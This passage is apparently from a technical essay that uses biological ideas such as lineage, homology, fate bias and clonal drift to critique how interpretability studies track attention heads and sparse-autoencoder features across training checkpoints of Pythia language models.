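An older experiment by Olsson and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe, seems to conflict with this. When Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token head's contribution into the architecture, one-layer models acquired a form of in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The usual score for in-context learning measures how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, and Şahin and colleagues found that this score mostly reflects copying, so the results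 may well be compatible.

### Heads that exchange roles

A function can also continue after the parts that performed it have stopped doing so. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed attention heads through the training of several Pythia models. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A name-mover head attends to the right name, here "Mary", and copies it.

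In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 took on this role after about 4 billion tokens of training (roughly step 2,000) and suddenly lost it at 30 billion (roughly step 14,000). Another role, promoting the next item in a sequence such as "Friday" after "Thursday", belonged mainly to head 9 of layer 5. That head lost the role towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 became better at it.

The model's performance and method both stayed fairly steady. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the name task contributed at every checkpoint, pooling whichever heads performed that step at the time. The scores for the heads that directly choose the name stayed above 70 percent, and those for the other steps were generally above 50 percent. The scores did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

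*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* reports that latents 68813, 50159 and 69636 take turns in the subject-verb agreement task. This looks similar to the exchanges between attention heads, but a crosscoder can create the pattern by dividing one feature among several latents. Attention heads have fixed positions in the network, so their exchanges can't come from an error in matching them across checkpoints.

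Training does not copy weights from layer 5 to layer 11, so head 0 of layer 11 is not a daughter of the head it replaced. Its rise might still be connected to the old head's decline. As the old head weakened, the model may have started making the errors that head used to prevent, and training may have strengthened another head to correct them. Or the new head may have improved first, which would have weakened the training signal that maintained the old one. Tigges and colleagues do not settle the mechanism. One could test the first explanation by returning to a checkpoint before the exchange, freezing the old head and continuing training. If the new head still grew stronger, the old head's decline could not be the cause.

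### Old parts in a new strategy

The opposite case, in which the parts remain and their function changes, is better evidence of descent. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) again used labeled characters but kept each character's label the same throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the context or memorize it.

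The model first learned to read the label from the context. Later it recalled the label from training instead, but could do so only if that label also appeared in the context. The heads in layer 1 changed from attending to the previous token to attending to their own token. The heads in layer 2, which had served as induction heads, hardly changed and became part of the new strategy.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints. They combined the second half of the final network with the first half from each earlier checkpoint. For checkpoints after the first phase of training, the combined network behaved almost exactly as the original had at the same checkpoint, even when the original still used the old strategy. We therefore know from a direct test, rather than from resemblance, that the same parts served both strategies.

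The final network's second layer also depends on the first, although its strategy doesn't require this. A one-layer network can learn to recall labels in this way, but the two-layer network's accuracy fell from 98.7 percent to 57.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when its second layer had to choose which label to copy without the first layer's output. This dependence is probably a trace of how the strategy developed, and so resembles an inherited mark.

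But Singh and colleagues found that the first strategy could emerge quickly only because the second, which later replaced it, was slowly developing at the same time and needed the same layer-2 parts. Because the earlier strategy depended on the later one, the two are not related as mother and daughter cells are.

### When developers copy parts of a network

Some methods do make literal copies. In sparse upcycling, developers turn an ordinary trained model into a mixture-of-experts model, where a small router sends each token to a few of several parallel blocks, called experts. They make the experts by copying a trained feedforward block several times, and they add a new router. Each expert has one mother, the original block, and starts with a full copy of its weights. A neuron's position is an inherited mark, because neuron 512 in every expert began as neuron 512 in the original block.

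Whether the copies diverge depends on the router. Suppose each expert has a single weight, which starts at 1. The best weight is 1.5 for code and 0.5 for prose, and each training step moves an expert's weight a tenth of the way towards the best weight for the tokens it receives. If one expert receives only code and the other only prose, their weights after ten steps are 1.33 and 0.67. If both receive the same even mixture at every step, both stay at 1. Real experts have millions of weights, but they too remain identical if they start as copies and receive identical updates.

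Upcycling copies blocks, not individual features. All the experts read from and write to the same residual stream, so a feature there has no separate copy for each expert. Even within an expert, a feature spread over many neurons could change while the neurons keep their positions.

Researchers can also copy a whole network by starting two training runs from one checkpoint. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which the two runs differed only in the random noise of training. Runs that separated early could reach solutions with a barrier between them, meaning the loss rises along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. Runs that separated later tended to have no barrier. This suggests copies diverge less the later they separate, although Barez and colleagues caution that two networks without a barrier may still work differently.

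Such pairs could help distinguish inheritance from convergence. Networks with no common ancestor also develop in much the same way. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows that attention heads that attend to the previous token appear at roughly the same checkpoints in Pythia-14M models trained from different random weights. That resemblance must come from the data, the architecture and the training method. If two copies share certain features more often than separately started networks do, those features would be better evidence of inheritance.

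### Homology and the case for "lineage"

Biologists also have to distinguish inheritance from convergence when they compare organs. Two structures are homologous if both derive from one structure in a common ancestor, whatever they do now. A human arm and a bat's wing are homologous as forelimbs. A bat's wing and an insect's wing do the same job but evolved separately, so they are only analogous.

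The reused layer-2 heads resemble a limb that has taken on a new job. The heads that exchanged roles in Pythia-160M are closer to the wings of bats and insects, which are separate structures that do the same job. Matching by firing pattern favors the second kind of similarity, because it compares what latents respond to, not where they came from. Strictly, homology is a relation between structures in different descendants of a common ancestor, so it fits two runs started from one checkpoint better than two checkpoints of a single run.

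The best case for keeping the word "lineage" comes from evolutionary biology, where it can also mean a population that persists while its members die and others replace them. Each stage of such a lineage must arise from the one before, but it doesn't need a single mother. A feature could qualify if the network kept representing it while gradually changing the weights involved. The latent that narrowed from both senses of "firm" to companies is a plausible candidate. The one that went from "ignorance" to "Function" is plausible only if someone can show what connected the two.

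To test whether a later feature descends from an earlier one, a researcher could return to the checkpoint with the earlier feature, change the weights to remove that feature, and continue training on the same text. If the later feature then takes longer to form or never forms, and removing an unrelated feature of similar strength has no such effect, the later feature probably grew out of the earlier one.

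If the later feature still formed on schedule without the earlier one, that would not disprove descent. When an embryo loses a cell, other cells can sometimes produce the same tissue, but this doesn't change which cell the tissue comes from in an undisturbed embryo. Networks also have backup components that can take over. After a negative result, researchers would therefore need a second test in the original run, such as exchanging weights between checkpoints, to see whether the later feature still used the components that had produced the earlier one.

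## Fate bias and clonal expansion

Fate bias and clonal expansion both describe what happens to one cell's descendants, so biologists can measure them only if they know which cells those are. Features have no record of descent, but Stecher and colleagues report results that resemble both. They report that latents' firing patterns early in training help predict which latents will last, and that the lasting ones seem to draw in more and more of the others.

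### Counting the cell types in a clone

Biologists measure fate bias by comparing each clone's mix of cell types with the population's. *CellDestiny*, a program for analyzing barcoded cells, takes as input a table of how often each barcode appeared in each cell type.

Weinreb and colleagues collected such data by barcoding mouse blood-forming cells, growing them in culture and sequencing RNA from samples taken on days 2, 4 and 6. According to *Inferring cell differentiation maps from lineage tracing data*, which reanalyzes the experiment, 49,302 cells had a readable barcode. Of these, 23,770 were still undifferentiated. The rest were 8,555 neutrophils, 8,165 monocytes, 5,514 basophils (another type of white blood cell) and 3,298 other mature cells. 5,864 barcodes appeared in more than one cell, so those clones averaged at most about eight recovered cells each.

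Whether a clone counts as biased toward a fate depends on which cells it is compared with. Neutrophils make up 17 percent of all the cells but 34 percent of the mature ones. A clone of two neutrophils and six basophils is 25 percent neutrophils, so it is biased toward neutrophils compared with all the cells, but away from them compared with the mature cells.

Testing thousands of clones also makes it easier to mistake chance for bias. If each mature cell independently had a 34 percent chance of being a neutrophil, a clone of eight mature cells would contain at least seven neutrophils about 0.3 percent of the time. Among 5,864 clones of that size, about 16 would do so by chance.

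### What sister cells revealed

Because sequencing destroys a cell, Weinreb and colleagues let the marked cells divide before taking the first sample. They sequenced some of the sister cells on day 2 and let others keep growing, then used the fates of the surviving cells to estimate what the sequenced ones would have become.

Gene expression on day 2 partly predicted fate. But sister cells that matured in separate wells had more similar fates than their early gene expression could explain. Since they no longer shared their surroundings, the similarity probably came from an inherited fate bias that RNA sequencing did not detect.

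Comparing sister cells can show whether cells are already committed to a fate. Suppose that half of all cells with a certain pattern of gene expression become neutrophils and half become monocytes. Each cell might have an even chance of either fate, or half the cells might already be committed to each. Observing one outcome per cell can't distinguish these possibilities, but observing pairs of sisters can, because sisters would agree half the time in the first case and always in the second.

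### Predicting which latents last

The closest result for features comes from Stecher and colleagues, who used logistic regression to predict which latents would be persistent carriers, the selected group of long-lived lineages, at the end of training. The regression computes a score from a weighted sum of six properties of each latent's firing at step 1,000. The study gives two different lists of the six properties, but both include containment, and in both the breadth or variety of a latent's firing is among the strongest predictors.

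Stecher and colleagues report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen carrier scores higher than a randomly chosen non-carrier. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They tested the predictor on each fifth of the latents after fitting it on the rest. In the smaller model, each fifth contained only about seven carriers, and the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87.

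A high AUC can coexist with a poor list of candidates when the thing one is looking for is rare. Only 37 of Pythia-160M's 3,198 living latents at step 1,000 were future carriers. With an AUC of 0.80, an average of about 630 non-carriers score higher than each carrier. Precision, the share of selected latents that really are carriers, shows the effect:

| Highest-scoring latents selected | Carriers among them | Precision |
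| --- | --- | --- |
| 37 | 4 | 10.8% |
| 74 | 5 | 6.8% |
| 185 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 370 | 17 | 4.6% |
| All 3,198 | 37 | 1.2% |

Carriers are about nine times as common among the top 37 latents as in the whole set, so the predictor is informative. But 33 of those 37 are not carriers, and a list of 370 latents still misses more than half of the carriers.

Much of that information could come from the layer. Of the 37 future carriers, 22 are in layer 2, 11 in layer 5, four in layer 8 and none in layer 11. Ranking latents by layer, earliest first, would give an AUC of about 0.75. To show that the predictor does more than this, Stecher and colleagues tested it on each layer in turn after fitting it on the other three, and report AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79. That is the right test, but the AUC of 0.76 for layer 11 can't be correct as described, because calculating an AUC requires at least one carrier and layer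 11 has none.

### Whether a latent has a fate bias

Unlike a barcoded cell with many descendants, a latent at step 1,000 has only one recorded outcome, which is whether it became a carrier. If 5 percent of the latents with a certain score become carriers, each might have had a 5 percent chance, or one in 20 might have been certain to become a carrier and the rest certain not to. Comparing sister cells resolved this ambiguity for blood, but a single training run offers no equivalent comparison. To estimate one latent's probability of becoming a carrier, researchers would have to restart training from step 1,000 many times, with the text in a different order each time, and count the runs in which the latent became one.

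The outcome also differs from a cell type. Biologists can identify a neutrophil from its own properties, without knowing its history, but a latent becomes a carrier only if it continues to have matches at later checkpoints. Anything that makes a latent easier to match therefore makes it look more likely to last. The definition of a carrier may also make the outcome easier to predict. If carriers must be roots (latents that contain at least ten others), containment at step 1,000 is an early measurement of part of the outcome.

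How easily a latent can be matched is predictable even when the network doesn't change. Lim and colleagues used six statistics to predict which latents reappear in SAEs with other seeds, and got an AUC of 0.85 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M, about as high as the AUCs for carriers. Their task was somewhat easier, because they left out latents that reappeared in only one of the two other SAEs. Still, an AUC of about 0.8 is possible without any development in the network.

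Broad firing is a weaker explanation, since firing frequency alone gave AUCs of only 0.57 and 0.56 for the same two models. But reappearance was more predictable for SAEs with little training, like those in the carrier study. For Pythia-70M, the AUC from all six statistics was 0.94 after 50 million tokens and 0.87 after a billion. One test would be to train a second SAE at step 1,000, keep only the latents that appear in both SAEs, and check whether the score still picks out future carriers among them.

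About a third of the carriers (35 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Pythia-410M) were already weakly active in the untrained network, firing on between 0.1 and 1 percent of the sample. Another table in the study gives 39 percent for Pythia-160M. Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training partly amplifies structure already present in the random weights.

This would suggest a bias only if the share were higher than among other latents, just as a clone's share of neutrophils is hard to interpret without the share in the whole population. The study does not report the share for other latents. If a third of the latents that never became carriers were also weakly active at step 0, early activity would not help predict which latents become carriers. Links to step 0 are also the least reliable, because SAEs trained on random networks reproduce poorly.

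### How clones grow by chance

Chance alone can produce a clone with many living cells, without any advantage such as a mutation that helps its cells divide.

Teixeira, Nadarajan and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic homeostasis in human airway epithelium is achieved by neutral competition*, traced clones in the lining of human airways using naturally occurring mutations in mitochondrial DNA that disable an enzyme. They found 844 patches of cells marked by these mutations among 12.7 million cells from seven patients. A dividing cell in this tissue sometimes produces two more dividing cells and sometimes two cells that mature and stop dividing. These outcomes balance on average, so the tissue stays the same size, but an individual clone can grow, shrink or die out at random, which biologists call neutral drift.

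The simplest version of the mathematics assumes that every cell duplicates at a rate r and is lost at the same rate. For clones that each start from one cell, after time t:

share of clones surviving = 1/(1 + rt)

average size of surviving clones = 1 + rt

The product of the two is always 1, so the growth of the survivors exactly makes up for the clones lost. Starting with 100 clones:

| rt | Surviving clones | Average cells per surviving clone | Total cells |
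| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The surviving clones also differ greatly in size. When rt is 9, about 4 percent of them have more than 30 cells. Teixeira and colleagues found clones of 30 to 40 cells alongside clones of one or two. Although new mutations kept marking cells, older patients did not have many more clones, which fits the steady loss of old clones. Drift was faster in smokers, most likely because their cells turned over faster. A difference in clone growth between two tissues therefore need not mean that any clone had an advantage.

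A clone's size also depends on its age. *Evolutionary dynamics of paroxysmal nocturnal hemoglobinuria* simulates a rare blood disease, assuming that the mutant cells have no advantage. About 83 percent of the simulated clones disappeared. When two clones were present, the older one was likely to be larger.

To show that a clone has an advantage, biologists therefore have to rule out drift. In *Spatial constraints govern competition of mutant clones in human epidermis*, the largest clones in small samples of skin made up 40 percent of the cells. The probability of a clone that large under neutral drift was about 4 in 10 trillion. Körber, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and quantifying clonal selection in somatic stem cells*, look at the mutations in a whole tissue sample instead. When a clone with an advantage expands, every mutation its founding cell carried becomes common too.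 This leaves a bulge in the distribution of mutation frequencies that drift alone wouldn't produce.

A mutant clone with a competitive advantage can still die out. *Biased competition between Lgr5 intestinal stem cells driven by oncogenic mutation* models a mutant stem cell that replaces a normal neighbor at rate λ(1 + δ) and is replaced by one at rate λ(1 − δ). In a group of ten stem cells, the clone of a single mutant with an advantage of δ = 0.2 eventually takes over about 34 percent of the time and otherwise dies out. A cell with no advantage takes over 10 percent of the time.

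Latents don't duplicate, but a similar effect arises when a study follows only those that survive. Suppose a latent fires on 200 sample tokens, gains or loses 100 at random between checkpoints, and counts as dead if it fires on fewer than 100. After two transitions, the four equally likely results are 400, 200, 200 and 0. The average is 200, but the average of the survivors is 267. A set of long-lived latents can therefore seem to have broadened even if latents in general did not.

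### Whether carriers recruit other latents

Stecher and colleagues measure this recruitment by coverage, the share of living latents that one can reach from a carrier by following containment links, including the carriers themselves. In Pythia-410M, coverage rose from 23 percent at step 1,000 to 53 percent at the end of training. In Pythia-160M, it rose from 31 to 64 percent:

| Step | Living latents | Inside the hierarchy | Coverage |
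| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3,198 | 987 | 30.9% |
| 10,000 | 3,606 | 1,202 | 33.3% |
| 40,000 | 3,054 | 1,433 | 46.9% |
| 80,000 | 3,115 | 1,396 | 44.8% |
| 120,000 | 2,295 | 1,415 | 61.7% |
| 143,000 | 2,408 | 1,535 | 63.7% |

The largest jump in coverage, from 44.8 to 61.7 percent, added only 19 latents to the hierarchy. The total number of latents fell by 820, mostly because the SAE for layer 11 stopped working. If the total at the end had still been 3,198, coverage would have been 48 percent, so about half of the rise since step 1,000 comes from the shrinking total.

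Selecting carriers in hindsight could account for part of the rest. Stecher and colleagues identified carriers by how long they lasted, then looked back at how much each one contained. In the drift example above, the ten clones that survive until rt = 9 make up 10 percent of the cells at the start and all of them at the end, although no clone has an advantage. Something similar may have happened in Pythia-160M, where the number of roots fell from 751 at step 1,000 to 254 at the end. Carriers were at most 5 percent of the roots at first and 20 percent at the end, so their share of the hierarchy could grow just because other roots disappeared. A fairer test would be to choose a set of broad latents at step 1,000, without knowing which would last, and track that set's coverage.

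A containment link also doesn't mean that a latent is newly formed. Stecher and colleagues recompute the links at each checkpoint, so an old latent can join the hierarchy because a carrier has broadened to include its tokens. The latent then counts as recruited even if it is older than the carrier and hasn't changed. As in a chain of matches, the latents at the two ends of a chain of containment links may never fire on the same token, because the last latent might overlap with the middle one only on tokens where the first doesn't fire.

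### Containment by chance

A latent that fires on many tokens will contain others by chance. If latent u fires on 30 percent of the sample and latent v fires independently on 200 tokens, u will fire on about 60 of those 200. Lift, a standard correction, divides the share of v's tokens on which u fires by the share of all tokens on which u fires. Here the lift is 0.3/0.3, or 1, as expected by chance. Stecher and colleagues require a lift above 2, which would rule out this pair.

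But their printed formula also divides by the share of tokens on which v fires. Since v fires on 1 percent of the sample, the lift becomes 0.3/(0.3 × 0.01), or 100, and the pair passes easily. Any latent that fires on less than half the tokens would pass by chance alone. This may be a misprint, but if the code uses the same formula, the requirement excludes almost no pairs.

Two other findings suggest that the links are not purely due to chance. Stecher and colleagues set the minimum containment at each checkpoint so that no more than ten links should arise by chance, and the final hierarchy has hundreds. They also found that the decoder directions of linked carriers in Pythia-410M had a median cosine of about 0.43, more than four times that of unlinked carriers in the same pairs of layers. Linked latents therefore seem to have something in common in the network. But latents that fire on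 the same kinds of text may share tokens and directions for that reason alone, regardless of which appeared first. A useful comparison would be the coverage of 51 latents that fire as broadly as the carriers but did not last.

Coverage also depends on dictionary size. At the end of Pythia-160M's training, 1,535 latents were inside the hierarchy and 873 were outside. If a larger dictionary split each latent inside the hierarchy in two, and all the halves stayed above the minimum of 100 tokens, coverage would rise to 78 percent without any change in the network. Coverage would fall if many of the halves fell below that minimum.

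A latent may also have no match in a larger dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on a Gemini model and measured the share of latents in each that had a match in all the larger dictionaries tested. The share was 59 percent for the SAE with 512 latents, 73 percent for the one with 4,096 and 48 percent for the one with 32,768. Making the smaller SAEs less sparse lowered these shares to 43, 59 and 39 percent. A count of recruited latents is therefore meaningful only for a particular dictionary size and sparsity.

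### Measuring growth without descent

Researchers can measure whether a kind of feature has grown in number without deciding which features descend from which. They can define a group by a property that applies at every checkpoint, such as latents that fire at least 90 percent of the time on French text, and measure the group's size at each checkpoint. The group's members may change completely from one checkpoint to the next.

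Two simple measures are the group's share of all firings and its share of activation energy (average squared strength). One can fall while the other rises. If a latent that fired with strength 1 on 400 tokens now fires with strength 2 on 200, it fires half as often but has twice the energy. Reporting both measures would show that the latent has become narrower and stronger.

Adding up the energies of individual latents can be misleading when the latents fire together. If two latents each add a vector of length 1 on the same token, their energies sum to 2, but the combined vector has a squared length of 4 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The masking test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* avoids this by removing a group of latents at once and measuring the fall in explained variance. If an SAE explains 89 percent of the variance in a network's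 activations but only 80 percent without its French latents, those latents account for 9 percentage points. The test works for any group and doesn't require matching latents between checkpoints.

These measures still depend on the SAE, so, like matching, they need a second SAE with a different seed at each checkpoint as a control. As with decoder norms, a share can also rise because something else has shrunk. An SAE that keeps 32 latents active per token produces at most 640,000 firings on 20,000 tokens, however many latents are alive, so when some latents die, others tend to fire in their place. Dividing the variance the group explains by the activations' total variance at a fixed early checkpoint, as well as by the current total, would show whether the group itself has grown.
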